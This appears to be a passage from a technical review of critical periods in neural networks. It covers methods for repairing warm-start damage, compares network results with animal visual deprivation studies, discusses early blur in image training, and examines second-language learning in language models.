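Replacing all the weights with random ones and training again would repair any deficit. A repair is therefore only interesting if it takes less training than this or keeps something that a new network would lack. Pawlak's results do not show that his resets do either. His networks had 160 epochs of clean training after the reset, and a control that started from random weights was at least as accurate after the same amount of training. He did not test whether the reset networks could still classify blurred pictures.

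Ash and Adams looked for this kind of advantage directly. They tried batch sizes from 16 to 128 and learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, varying both between the two phases of training. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the time spent on the first half of the data.

Ash and Adams then measured the correlation between each network's weights at the start and at the end of the second phase. In warm-started ResNets that classified new pictures well, the final weights correlated little with the starting weights. They found no such relationship for logistic regression, where a warm start does no harm. They concluded that the successful ResNets had forgotten the first phase. The low correlation alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because weights can change a great deal while a network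 keeps some of its features, but the warm start also saved these networks no training time, which supports the conclusion.

A high learning rate also changes the whole network when only part of it may need repair. Pawlak raises this problem for deficits that affect a few classes, and resets repaired those deficits less well.

### Shrink and perturb

Shrink-and-perturb, the remedy that Ash and Adams proposed, keeps some of the benefit of the earlier training. When new data arrive, the trainer multiplies every weight by the same constant, adds a little random noise, and then trains on all the data:

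$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\theta_i + p_i, \qquad p_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

With $\lambda=1$ and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and with $\lambda=0$ nothing of the old network remains. In practice, Ash and Adams use scaled-down weights from a newly initialized network as the noise, because different kinds of weights need different amounts.

Shrinking a network's weights can leave its predictions unchanged. Suppose each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, and the network has no batch normalization or bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). Multiplying a layer's weights by $\lambda$ then multiplies its output by $\lambda$, so scaling all $L$ layers multiplies every class score by $\lambda^L$. The same class still has the highest score, so the network predicts it with less confidence.

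The loss of confidence brings the gradients from old and new pictures closer in size. Suppose a three-layer network of this kind chooses between two classes and gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 for an old picture and 0.2 for a new one. The new picture's error signal is then 800 times as large (0.8 against 0.001). With $\lambda=0.6$, the scores shrink to 22% of their old values. The probabilities become 0.82 and 0.43, and the new picture's signal is only about three times as large. The old pictures again influence how the network changes, even though it still classifies them correctly.

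Real networks behave approximately like this. In a ResNet, only extreme shrinking damaged the predictions, because batch normalization compensates for the change in scale. A simpler network with bias terms tolerated any $\lambda$ down to about 0.6.

In Ash and Adams' experiment with small instalments of data, a ResNet with $\lambda=0.6$ was as accurate as one restarted from random weights with each instalment, and it trained much faster. Stronger shrinking sometimes gave higher accuracy but took longer to train. In their pre-training experiments, where the second dataset differed from the first, a network with $\lambda=0.3$ did at least as well as both a warm-started network and a randomly initialized one.

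Noise alone is a much worse remedy. These are the results when Ash and Adams added noise to a warm-started network without shrinking it:

| Size of the noise | Accuracy | Training time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.8% | 13.6 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 52.9% | 16.5 minutes |
| 0.001 | 53.5% | 38.0 minutes |
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 165.3 minutes |

A network trained from scratch reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Training with enough noise to nearly close the gap took almost five times as long. Noise damages what the network has learned, while moderate shrinking leaves most of its predictions unchanged.

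### Why does shrinking work?

Balanced gradients may be only part of the explanation. Shrinking only the top layer also lowers the network's confidence, but it did not improve on a plain warm start. Penalizing confident predictions during training did not close the gap either. Both results suggest that the lower layers must also change, though neither is decisive, since shrinking one layer lowers confidence less than shrinking all of them.

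Shrink-and-perturb may help partly because it raises the effective learning rate. With batch normalization and plain gradient descent, the effective rate is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, so multiplying the weights by 0.6 raises it by a factor of 2.8. With Adam, which Ash and Adams used in most of these experiments, the factor is closer to 1.7 because Adam's step size depends less on the size of the gradient. Lyle and colleagues found in 2025 that larger steps relative to the weights help warm-started classifiers, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by shrinking the weights and lowering the learning rate just enough to keep the effective rate unchanged. If the benefit disappeared, step size would be the main cause.

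*DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) attributes the damage to memorization instead. In its model, each picture contains features shared with other pictures of its class, such as a cat's face, and noise of its own, such as the grass behind the cat. The network learns a feature if it appears in enough of the pictures the network has not yet fitted. It then fits the remaining pictures by memorizing their noise, after which they produce no gradient.

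For example, suppose learning a feature takes 100 pictures that the network has not yet fitted, and each instalment of data has 60 pictures that the network could classify only with that feature. A network trained from scratch on two instalments has 120 such pictures and learns the feature. A warm-started network has only 60 in the first instalment, so it memorizes them. When the second instalment arrives, the first 60 no longer produce a gradient, so the network again has only 60 and memorizes those too. The same happens with every later instalment, so the network never learns the feature. On this account, a good repair should keep the learned features and erase the memorized noise, so that all the pictures produce a gradient again.

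DASH, short for direction-aware shrinking, compares the direction of the weights with the gradient of the loss. It shrinks weights less if they seem to encode useful features and more if they seem to encode noise. Shin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with the data supplied in 50 instalments. DASH gave higher test accuracy than shrink-and-perturb or training from scratch, and it needed fewer steps. The model of memorization is highly simplified, so DASH's success supports it only indirectly.

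### Harsher starts and newer repairs

In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) compared existing repair methods on networks that had a much worse start. They trained the networks first on 10% of the data, with half of the labels replaced by random ones, and then on all the data with correct labels. They tested four pairs of networks and image datasets, from a small network on handwritten digits to VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet.

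Four of the repairs were meant to keep networks trainable, for example by reviving silent units or pulling weights back towards their initial values. All four made training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on new pictures. This makes sense because the damaged networks could already fit their training data. Shin and colleagues likewise found that methods designed for changing tasks did not help with an ordinary warm start. Showing that a method preserves a network's ability to fit new data is therefore weak evidence that it repairs the kind of damage seen in this report's image experiments.

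Data augmentation helped a good deal and weight decay somewhat. Resetting just the top part of the network improved on the other repairs only in VGG-16, where that part holds 18% of the weights. A version of shrink-and-perturb worked best, and adding augmentation and weight decay brought the networks close to ones trained from scratch. But this version combined 80% of each weight's initial value with 20% of its trained value, so little of the earlier training can have survived.

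To avoid losing so much, Lee and colleagues propose training two copies of a network, the Hare and the Tortoise. The Hare learns in the usual way, while the Tortoise's weights are a running average of the Hare's:

$$w_T \leftarrow \mu w_T + (1-\mu)w_H$$

Here $\mu$ is slightly below one. The trainer periodically replaces the Hare's weights with the Tortoise's, which discards the Hare's most recent changes and keeps what has built up slowly. Lee and colleagues report accuracy competitive with resetting methods, without the sudden drop that follows an ordinary reset. The method also helped two reinforcement-learning algorithms learn Atari games from limited experience.

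Other methods reset only the parts of a network that seem to be doing little. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) describes one, continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a small share of the least useful units. This preserves most of the old knowledge, but it may not repair the damage from blur, because the units that adapted to blurred pictures are probably in heavy use and so wouldn't be reset.

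*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* also uses shrinking, to build larger language models from smaller ones. Losses were lowest with shrink factors of about 0.2 to 0.4, and adding noise worked substantially better than filling the extra space with zeros. The goal was to train the larger model faster, so the result doesn't show whether shrinking repairs a deficit.

Some warm starts may need no special repair. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* (2025) reports that they don't harm generalization under standard training methods such as data augmentation, both in networks trained from scratch and in pre-trained models. But a gap remained in Verwimp and colleagues' experiments despite augmentation and a decaying learning rate, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments despite augmentation. Those two tests were harsher, since one added new classes and the other began with wrong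 labels. Ordinary training may well be enough when the new data are of the same kind as the old.

### What "irreversible" should mean

Damage can be defined as reversible under a given training procedure and compute budget if the network reaches its control's accuracy while retaining a specified part of what it had learned. The procedure has to include the learning-rate schedule, because 160 epochs on clean images after a long period of training on blurred ones gave very different results depending on whether the learning rate was reset.

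The natural limit on compute for the repair is the amount needed to train a new network on clean data. A repair that takes more may still be worthwhile if the old data are no longer available, or if the network has a skill that would take a lot of compute to teach again. The network might retain accuracy on an earlier task, or just a head start that shortens later training.

By this definition, Ash and Adams showed that shrink-and-perturb reverses the harm from a warm start in the networks they tested, with less training than starting again would take. Pawlak's reset nearly reverses the harm from blur, if the network need not retain anything from its earlier training. Researchers could test whether it does retain something by counting the clean epochs that a reset network needs to match its control. If it needs as many as a network with random weights, and can no longer classify blurred pictures,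 repairing it would have no advantage over training a new one.

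## How far does the comparison with brains hold?

Networks and young animals both suffer the most lasting harm when a deficit coincides with rapid early learning. The network experiments show that this pattern can arise without the biological machinery that opens and closes critical periods in a brain. But interfering with that machinery in animals can shift or reopen the period, so the experiments don't show that the machinery is unimportant in animals. The comparison is also awkward because newborn babies see a blurred world, and some researchers think this helps them.

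### Closing one eye

In 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that when they sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first two or three months, hardly any cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process sight, responded to that eye once it was reopened. In 1970, they reported that three months of closure from birth cut the share of cells an eye could influence from 85% to about 7%. Kittens became susceptible to eye closure near the start of their fourth week and stayed highly susceptible until the sixth to eighth week. Six days of closure in the fourth or fifth week did about as much damage as three months from birth. The susceptibility was gone by the end of the third month, and closing an adult cat's eye for over a year had no detectable effect. Some sight returned after the eye was reopened, but the cortex recovered very little in up to five years.

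Achille and colleagues compare their blur experiments with later studies of this kind. They compare the removal experiments with measurements of how sharply kittens could see after different periods with one eye closed from birth. They compare the 40-epoch sliding window with a 1980 study by Carl Olson and Ralph Freeman, who closed one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages and counted the cortical cells that had become disconnected from an eye. In both comparisons, the network and kitten curves have similar shapes.

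However, the kittens had one good eye, whereas the network's entire input was blurred. Cataracts in both eyes would be a closer match, but Achille and colleagues found too little animal data on cataracts to draw a comparable curve. The difference matters because much of the damage from closing one eye comes from competition between the two eyes. Wiesel and Hubel found in 1965 that closing both eyes harmed the cortex less than they had expected from their results with one eye closed.

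Rainer Guillery demonstrated the competition in 1972. Closing a kitten's eye stunts the cells that receive its signals in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex. Guillery also destroyed a small patch of the retina in the open eye. The closed eye's cells were not stunted in the part of the relay that corresponded to this patch, because they had no active competitors there.

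The two-pathway linear network best matches this result. Its blocked pathway learns little because the open pathway has already removed most of the error. The same equations imply a counterpart to Guillery's lesion. If the open pathway could not learn one mode, the error for that mode would remain, and the blocked pathway would learn it once the deficit ended.

### Darkness and inverted vision

George Mower found in 1991 that raising cats in the dark slows the time course of the critical period, so they remain susceptible to eye closure at ages when normal cats no longer are. Achille and colleagues compare this to their finding that replacing images with random noise does a neural network less lasting harm than blurring them. They chose noise partly because the eye's light-sensitive cells remain slightly active in darkness.

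Mower tested whether darkness changed the effect of a later deficit, while the network experiment tested the lasting effect of noise itself. A closer equivalent of Mower's experiment would train a network on noise, then on blurred pictures, and then on sharp ones. If noise delays the critical period, a blur that starts at epoch 100 should do more harm after 100 epochs of noise than after 100 epochs of sharp pictures.

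Upside-down pictures did not harm the network, and adults who wear inverting lenses also soon adapt. But those adults had already learned to see normally, whereas the network saw inverted pictures from the start of training.

### How a brain opens and closes the period

In the visual cortex, a critical period opens as inhibitory circuits mature. The cells in these circuits suppress the activity of other cells, and the most important are the fast-firing parvalbumin cells. The proteins BDNF and Otx2 help these cells mature, while a sugar chain called polysialic acid delays their maturation at first. Strengthening inhibition can open the period early, and weakening it can delay or prevent the period.

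Other changes then limit plasticity. Meshes of protein and sugar, called perineuronal nets, form around inhibitory cells and stabilize their connections. Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, carries molecules that stop the fibres from growing new branches. Meanwhile, immune cells called microglia remove synapses, the connections between neurons, and tend to remove those that receive less input.

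Researchers can release some of these brakes. When they used an enzyme to dissolve the perineuronal nets in rats, closing one eye shifted the cortex towards the open eye at an age when it normally would not. In mice, susceptibility to eye closure usually lasts from about day 20 to 32, but a mutation in a receptor for one of myelin's growth-blocking molecules extended it to day 45 or even day 120. Chemical signals linked to attention and reward also affect plasticity. Adult mice that heard a tone while researchers stimulated their acetylcholine or dopamine systems developed a larger cortical area for that tone.

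These results complicate the distinction between sensitive and critical periods. If a critical period is one whose effects are irreversible, a single drug that restores normal sight would mean reclassifying it as a sensitive period. The rat experiment showed only that the cortex could change again, which does not necessarily mean that it recovered.

### What similar curves can show

Many systems learn quickly at first and then level off, and a disturbance is likely to do most harm while they are still learning. Two such systems will have similar sensitivity curves even if they stop changing for different reasons. Achille and colleagues also smoothed the animal data with a formula that produces a single hump:

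$$f(t) = e^{-(t-d)/\tau_1} - k\,e^{-(t-d)/\tau_2}$$

Here $t$ is the animal's age, and $d$, $k$, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are free constants. With four constants to adjust, the formula can fit humps of many heights, widths and positions.

Comparing the timing doesn't provide a stricter test, because the network's training is measured in epochs and the kittens' age in days, and there is no independent basis for equating a 40-epoch window with 10 days. If the researchers had set a conversion rule in advance, they could have used the network's curve to predict the age at which kittens are most sensitive, and the prediction could have failed.

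The tasks also differed, as the kittens had to tell striped patterns from plain grey and the networks had to classify objects. The timing of the tests may have differed as well. Achille and colleagues describe the kittens in the removal comparison as "tested at the time of eye-opening", whereas their networks had 160 epochs of clean training before the final test. If the description is literal, the kitten curve measures how poor the kittens' sight was when the deficit ended, before they had a chance to recover.

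They also compare the trace of the Fisher information in a network with the number of synapses in a macaque's visual cortex. Both rise rapidly and then fall. But the trace can fall merely because the network has become more confident, and we wouldn't expect greater confidence to reduce the number of synapses.

Brains and networks can also be compared layer by layer. In animals, visual deprivation changes the primary visual cortex much more than the retina or the higher visual areas. In a network trained on blurred images, Fisher information shifted from the middle layers to the top ones and hardly changed in the lowest. The match is loose, because the top layers gained Fisher information while the higher visual areas change little, and because blur visibly altered the filters in the network's lowest layer.

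Achille and colleagues use critical periods mainly to study how networks process information, and they don't claim that networks are a valid model of the brain. The differences between the two systems matter less for their aim than they would for such a claim.

### Is a biological clock necessary?

An artificial network has no parvalbumin cells, perineuronal nets or myelin. It could still have something like a maturational clock, because a falling learning rate makes the weights harder to change as training goes on, regardless of what the network has learned. This would imitate a brake on plasticity fairly well, and raising the rate again would be like releasing the brake.

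But critical periods also appeared in networks trained with a constant learning rate. Only what these networks have learned changes during training, so critical periods in networks don't require anything to mature on a fixed timetable. Achille and colleagues suggest that critical periods in general may come from the way information is processed rather than from biochemistry.

This shows a possible cause in animals, but not necessarily the actual one. A brain could lose plasticity both because early learning commits its connections and because molecular brakes set in. The rat experiment is evidence that the brakes matter. Dissolving the nets made the cortex susceptible again, though it presumably left most of what the rats had learned intact. If early learning alone had ended the period, removing a brake should have made little difference. But age alone doesn't end it either, since Mower's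 cats show that experience affects the timing.

Achille and colleagues also propose that brains may prune synapses because they have already lost information plasticity, rather than losing plasticity because they prune. One test would be to block pruning in animals with normal vision. If closing an eye still stopped having an effect at the usual age, pruning could not be what ended the critical period.

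### Why a blurry start might help

A newborn's eyesight is worse than 20/600, so it must be closer than 20 feet to see what an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) describes how sharpness approaches the adult level between six and twelve months and continues to improve until about age three. The blurred network is therefore like a baby whose sight fails to improve on time, while the control network, which sees sharp pictures from the first epoch, has no equivalent among normal babies.

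Children who have cataracts removed late often have trouble judging a face by the arrangement of its features (configural face analysis). The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggest instead that these children's vision is too sharp when they begin to see. On this account, a normal infant's poor eyesight makes the brain combine information over large areas of the visual field, which later helps with faces.

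The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes a test of this idea in convolutional networks trained to recognize faces. Networks that began with blurred pictures developed filters that covered larger areas. These filters did not shrink when the pictures became sharp, and training on blurred pictures followed by sharp ones gave the best overall performance.

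Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and got similar results, but they dispute the interpretation. The "overall performance" measure averaged accuracy over test pictures with different amounts of blur. On sharp pictures alone, the network trained only on sharp pictures did better. They also trained a network on a mix of blurred and sharp pictures throughout, and it had the highest average accuracy. So the benefit seems to come from seeing blurred pictures at some point rather than from seeing them first.

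They then tested the effect of training order more directly. One network trained on mixed pictures for 500 epochs, and another trained on only blurred pictures for 250 epochs before the same 500 epochs of mixed pictures. Despite the extra training, the second network was less accurate at every level of blur. Its filters were larger, but its features were less useful for recognizing new faces and indoor scenes.

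One reply is that a newborn can't receive the ideal mixture, so a gradual improvement in eyesight may be a good compromise between performance and what biology allows. This is plausible, but if it's right, the network results no longer show that a blurry start is better than a sharp one. The National Eye Institute also reports a suggestion that children might benefit if their sight improved more gradually after cataract surgery. Because the network results are disputed, they are a weak basis for changing treatment in this way.

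### A trade between sharp and damaged pictures

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* challenges the critical-period result directly. Its training method starts with strong blur, reduces it in steps, and uses mostly sharp pictures for the last 80% of training. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur with a width ($\sigma$) of two pixels lasts 13 epochs, a width of one pixel lasts 27, and the remaining 160 epochs are mostly sharp. These are the errors of ResNet-18 on ordinary test pictures and on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog:

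| Training | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Strong blur, reduced in steps | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| 20% blurred pictures throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |

Early blur made the network much better at classifying corrupted pictures and slightly worse at classifying clean ones. The researchers call this loss of accuracy marginal, but it was larger in some other networks. In a 56-layer ResNet, the error on clean pictures rose from 6.55% to 10.37%.

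The last row suggests that the timing of the blur contributed little. Mixing in blurred pictures throughout training gave about 94% of the benefit on corrupted pictures and did less harm to performance on clean ones. The main method also kept showing some blurred pictures so that the network wouldn't forget them. Its sampling formula makes 20% of the pictures blurred even in the last 160 epochs.

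The researchers tested one schedule that actually removed the blur, with 20 epochs of strong blur followed by 180 epochs of sharp pictures. The error on sharp pictures was 20.21%, almost four times that of ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting blurred pictures can't explain a failure on sharp ones, which the network had just trained on for 180 epochs. The result is also much worse than Achille and colleagues found after 20 epochs of blur, so it needs repeating before it can be used as evidence for or against the comparison with brains.

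### The best case for early blur

Jinsi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that temporary blur can help, because their networks became more accurate on sharp pictures. They trained a 50-layer ResNet to recognize 565 everyday categories, such as "dog" and "table", steadily reducing the blur to zero over the first 50 of 300 epochs. With greyscale pictures, these networks took about 25 epochs to overtake networks trained only on sharp pictures, then stayed ahead. They also did better after fine-tuning on 1,000 new categories, including specific breeds and species. Each result is an average of ten runs.

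The benefit of early blur almost vanished with colour pictures, perhaps because colour gave the networks a way to recognize objects besides shape. It was also less apparent when the learning rate followed a schedule instead of staying at 0.1. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that the schedule made training so effective that blur had little left to improve. Their weight decay was also 200 times as strong as in Achille and colleagues' ResNet-18, so early blur may have helped mainly because the networks were otherwise training poorly. They chose the 50-epoch blur after pilot runs in which it worked more reliably than longer periods.

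Their blur was also mild. It started at five pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, or about 2% of the width, and then shrank. Achille and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which we estimate is equivalent to a blur about two pixels wide, or 6% of the width, if the reduction averaged neighbouring pixels. They kept this blur at full strength until they removed it.

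The table compares training that starts with blurred pictures to the same later training without the blurred start, except in the row for *Mimicking Human Visual Development*, where the comparison is with training on sharp pictures only.

| Study | Early blur | Later pictures | Accuracy on sharp pictures | Accuracy on blurred or corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues | Strong, constant, various lengths | Sharp | Much lower after long blur | Not reported |
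| Vogelsang and colleagues | Strong, 250 of 500 epochs | Sharp | Lower | Higher |
| Katzhendler and Weinshall | Strong, 250 extra epochs | Mixed | Lower | Lower |
| *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* | Strong then weaker, 40 of 200 epochs | 20% blurred | Lower | Higher |
| Jinsi and colleagues, greyscale | Mild and fading, 50 of 300 epochs | Sharp | Higher | Not reported |

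Most of these results don't contradict the harmful-blur experiments. Vogelsang's and Achille's groups both found that early blur leaves a network with coarse filters that persist after the pictures become sharp. Coarse filters help with blurred faces but hurt with small, sharp photographs, so the same lasting change can be a benefit or a harm depending on the pictures. Only the greyscale networks did better on sharp pictures, and their blur was weaker than in Achille's experiments and faded steadily instead of staying at full strength.

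Whether the benefit lasts also depends on the task. In *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, Jang and Tong trained networks on either faces or objects while gradually reducing the blur. After training, the face networks still performed well on blurred images, but the object networks did not.

Newer studies extend the idea beyond sharpness. Vogelsang (2025) blurred video clips over time and found that networks kept combining information over longer stretches after the clips became clear, and generalized better than networks trained without the early blur. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) trains networks on video without labels, moving from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. Training without labels makes the comparison with infants fairer, because infants aren't told the correct category of everything they see.

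## Do language models have a critical period for a second language?

Language models trained in the ordinary way don't show either of the two best-known age effects in human language learning. They learn a second language about as well after long training on a first as they do when trained on both together, and they quickly forget the first once training on it stops. However, speech models that switch languages keep low-level traces of the first language long after they seem to have lost it.

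### Two patterns in people

Researchers call a person's or model's first language L1 and the second L2. People who start an L2 later usually end up less proficient in it. In 1989, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport asked Korean and Chinese immigrants to the United States to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. The older the immigrants had been when they first encountered English, the worse they did. A 2018 study of about two-thirds of a million English speakers also found a decline with age. There are exceptions, and researchers still disagree about when the decline begins and how steep it is.

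The other pattern is that children can forget their L1 entirely, while adults who emigrate rarely do. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues studied Korean-born adults whom French families had adopted as children. They showed no recognition of Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

A fall in plasticity would explain both patterns, because an L2 would be harder to learn and an L1 harder to lose if the brain changed less easily. Researchers disagree about the cause of the fall. In innate accounts, plasticity falls on a biological timetable, for example through the loss of a specialized language faculty or the pruning of synapses. In experience-based accounts, learning itself reduces plasticity.

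In 2000, Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph used small neural networks to describe one way that training could make later learning harder. In a network whose units have outputs $a$ between 0 and 1, the gradient through a unit is typically proportional to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 for an untrained unit with an output of 0.5, but only about 0.01 once training has pushed the output to 0.99. The unit then barely changes, even if the network makes large errors. Researchers call this entrenchment.

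### One language after another

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the strongest version of each account. The innate version holds that critical-period effects can't occur without built-in constraints, and the experience-based version holds that every successful learner will show them. Language models have no maturational timetable, so finding the effects in them would refute the innate version, while not finding them would refute the experience-based one.

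The researchers trained two kinds of transformer from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token in a text, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in hidden tokens. They paired English with German, a close relative, and with Finnish, which is unrelated. Each language had about 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and the models normally trained on each for six epochs.

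All the tests were in English, so English was the L2 in the experiments on learning and the L1 in those on forgetting. The first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which falls as predictions improve. The second was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The third was GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks for which the researchers first fine-tuned the model.

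| Schedule | Final result with English as L2 | Final result with English as L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages throughout (interleaved) | Similar to sequential or slightly worse | Retained |
| L1, then L2 (sequential) | Similar to interleaved or slightly better | Almost entirely lost |
| L1, then both | Worse than sequential in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Retained |
| English only | Best | Continued to improve |

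People who grow up with two languages usually become better at the second than people who start it late. The models showed no such advantage. GPT-2 scored about 75% on BLiMP whether the two languages were interleaved or trained one after the other, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for people. When the researchers extended training to 48 epochs per language, so that the second language began much later in the sequential schedule, the two schedules still gave almost equal results, though this experiment had only one run per condition.

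The English-only models did best, but they had trained on twice as much English text as the others. Their lead therefore doesn't show that learning German or Finnish first did any harm.

The models also forgot their L1, unlike human adults. After six epochs of German or Finnish, they had lost almost everything they had learned about English. Models that first trained on German or Finnish for longer, 48 epochs, still lost much of it when they learned an L2. Continuing to train on the L1 alongside the L2 prevented the loss, but adults who emigrate don't seem to need this.

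Forgetting the L1 makes the L2 comparison less clear. By the end of sequential training, a model can use all its weights for English, while an interleaved model has to handle two languages. Most human late learners also keep using their L1, so training on the L1 first and then on both languages matches their experience more closely. On that schedule, the two kinds of model gave opposite results.

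Constantinescu and colleagues also tried 11 first languages before English, including the programming language Java, with 100 million tokens each. English perplexity was slightly lower after more closely related languages. BLiMP scores showed no clear pattern, and Java helped more than most human languages did.

### The learning rate started again

The researchers restarted the learning rate when training on the L2 began, as is usual in fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that this may have made their models artificially plastic. A similar reset repaired most of the damage from blur in Pawlak's experiments. The language models may therefore have learned English well partly because the restart made their updates large when training on English began.

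This weakens the comparison with the original blur experiments, in which the learning rate kept falling. The results still show that knowing an L1 doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning an L2, which is enough to refute the strong experience-based claim. But they leave open what happens when the L2 is introduced while the learning rate is low.

Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found entrenchment because their networks were tiny, while modern models have spare capacity. The type of unit may also matter. The units in these GPT-2 and RoBERTa models don't level off at large positive inputs, so the kind of plasticity loss that Ellis and Lambon Ralph described is less likely.

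### Changing when the second language begins

Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, tried ten starting points for the second language, which can show how performance changes with the age of exposure in a way that two schedules can't. They used HuBERT, a model that learns from speech without transcripts, and trained it on recordings of adults talking to young children. Each model trained on Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, and then on English for the same 120,000 steps.

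The test used three recordings, such as "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig", and checked whether the model represented the third as closer to the first than to the second. English accuracy stayed the same or improved when models started English later. When English was the first language, models trained on it for longer lost more English accuracy after the language changed. Both results are the opposite of the human patterns, though a model that has learned more English also has more accuracy to lose.

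However, every model that began with another language did worse in English than one trained only on English for the same number of steps. This looks like lasting harm, but the gap was largest after the shortest L1 training, which doesn't fit a critical period. The gap may come from the training method. HuBERT learns by predicting labels that an earlier version of the model generates, and in this experiment the L1-trained model generated the labels for English. A model with little L1 training probably produced poor labels, which could explain both the gap and why it shrank with longer L1 training.

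*Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) describes GPT-2 models trained on 11 language pairs. Training on the second language (L2) began at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000. This resembles comparing bilinguals of the same age who started their L2 at different times, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that began last had a quarter as much L2 training as those that began first, and at a lower learning rate.

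### Building the human patterns into a model

Constantinescu and colleagues also tried to produce the human patterns deliberately, using a method called elastic weight consolidation. It makes the weights that mattered most for the L1 harder to move. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of L1 training. If they are near a minimum of the L1 loss, the loss rises approximately quadratically around them:

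$$L_{L1}(\theta) \approx L_{L1}(\theta^*) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, summed over the L1 training text. The full approximation also has a term for every pair of weights, but that would require far too much memory. During L2 training, the method adds the remaining sum to the loss as a penalty:

$$L(\theta) = L_{L2}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

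The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor of one half. The penalty is a substitute for the loss on L1 text, so the model can retain some of its L1 without training on any more of that text.

For example, suppose that a weight is 0 after L1 training and that the L2 loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, so the L2 alone would move it to 1. With the penalty, it settles at

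$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+2\lambda F}$$

If $\lambda=20$, a weight with a Fisher information of 0.001 moves to 0.96, almost all the way. A weight with a Fisher information of 0.1 moves only to 0.2, however long training continues. Constantinescu and colleagues saw a similar limit in their models, whose L2 performance didn't improve much even with 48 epochs of training.

With the penalty, models showed both human patterns, retaining part of their L1 and learning English much less well as an L2. The researchers chose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, so that final performance in the two languages was about equal. With a stronger penalty, models kept their L1 almost intact but learned very little of the L2. Keeping the L1 at the level of a monolingual model raised the L2 loss by about 1.5, so the probability of the correct token was typically about 4.5 times lower.

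This shows that a single change could cause both patterns, but it is weak evidence that a similar change happens in people. The penalty is designed to preserve earlier learning, so the L1's survival is unsurprising. The researchers also switched it on all at once after L1 training had finished, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the gradual decline with age.

*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) used the same penalty in a pilot study of a two-layer GPT-2's internal representations. The study had only one training run per condition and never varied when training on the second language began, so its results can't show whether a critical period exists.

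### Memory that grows during training

Some researchers think children learn languages well because their working memory is small. According to this "less is more" hypothesis, a child who can hold only a few words in mind notices simple, local patterns first, while an adult gets distracted by more complicated ones.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested this idea on L1 learning. In a transformer, each token draws on earlier tokens according to a score. They lowered this score by $m$ times the distance between the tokens, and reduced $m$ after every epoch $t$:

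$$m_t = m_0 r^t, \qquad 0<r<1$$

If $m$ starts at 1, the penalty cuts the relative weight of a word ten tokens back by a factor of about 22,000. With $r=0.6$, after nine epochs it cuts that weight by only about 10%. The model therefore begins with a very short memory, which grows quickly at first and then levels off.

The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on five million words of speech to children and, separately, on Wikipedia. These are their average scores on a test that, like BLiMP, uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

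| Memory limit | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Relaxed at a steady rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Relaxed quickly, then slowly | 62.2% | 59.1% |

Growing memory helped with both kinds of text, so the benefit doesn't depend on child-directed speech. But it didn't help with every kind of grammar. In the models trained on child-directed speech, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 95.2% on grammatical case but fell from 73.3% to 43.1% on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader must supply. All the models scored about 50% on subject-verb agreement, no better than guessing.

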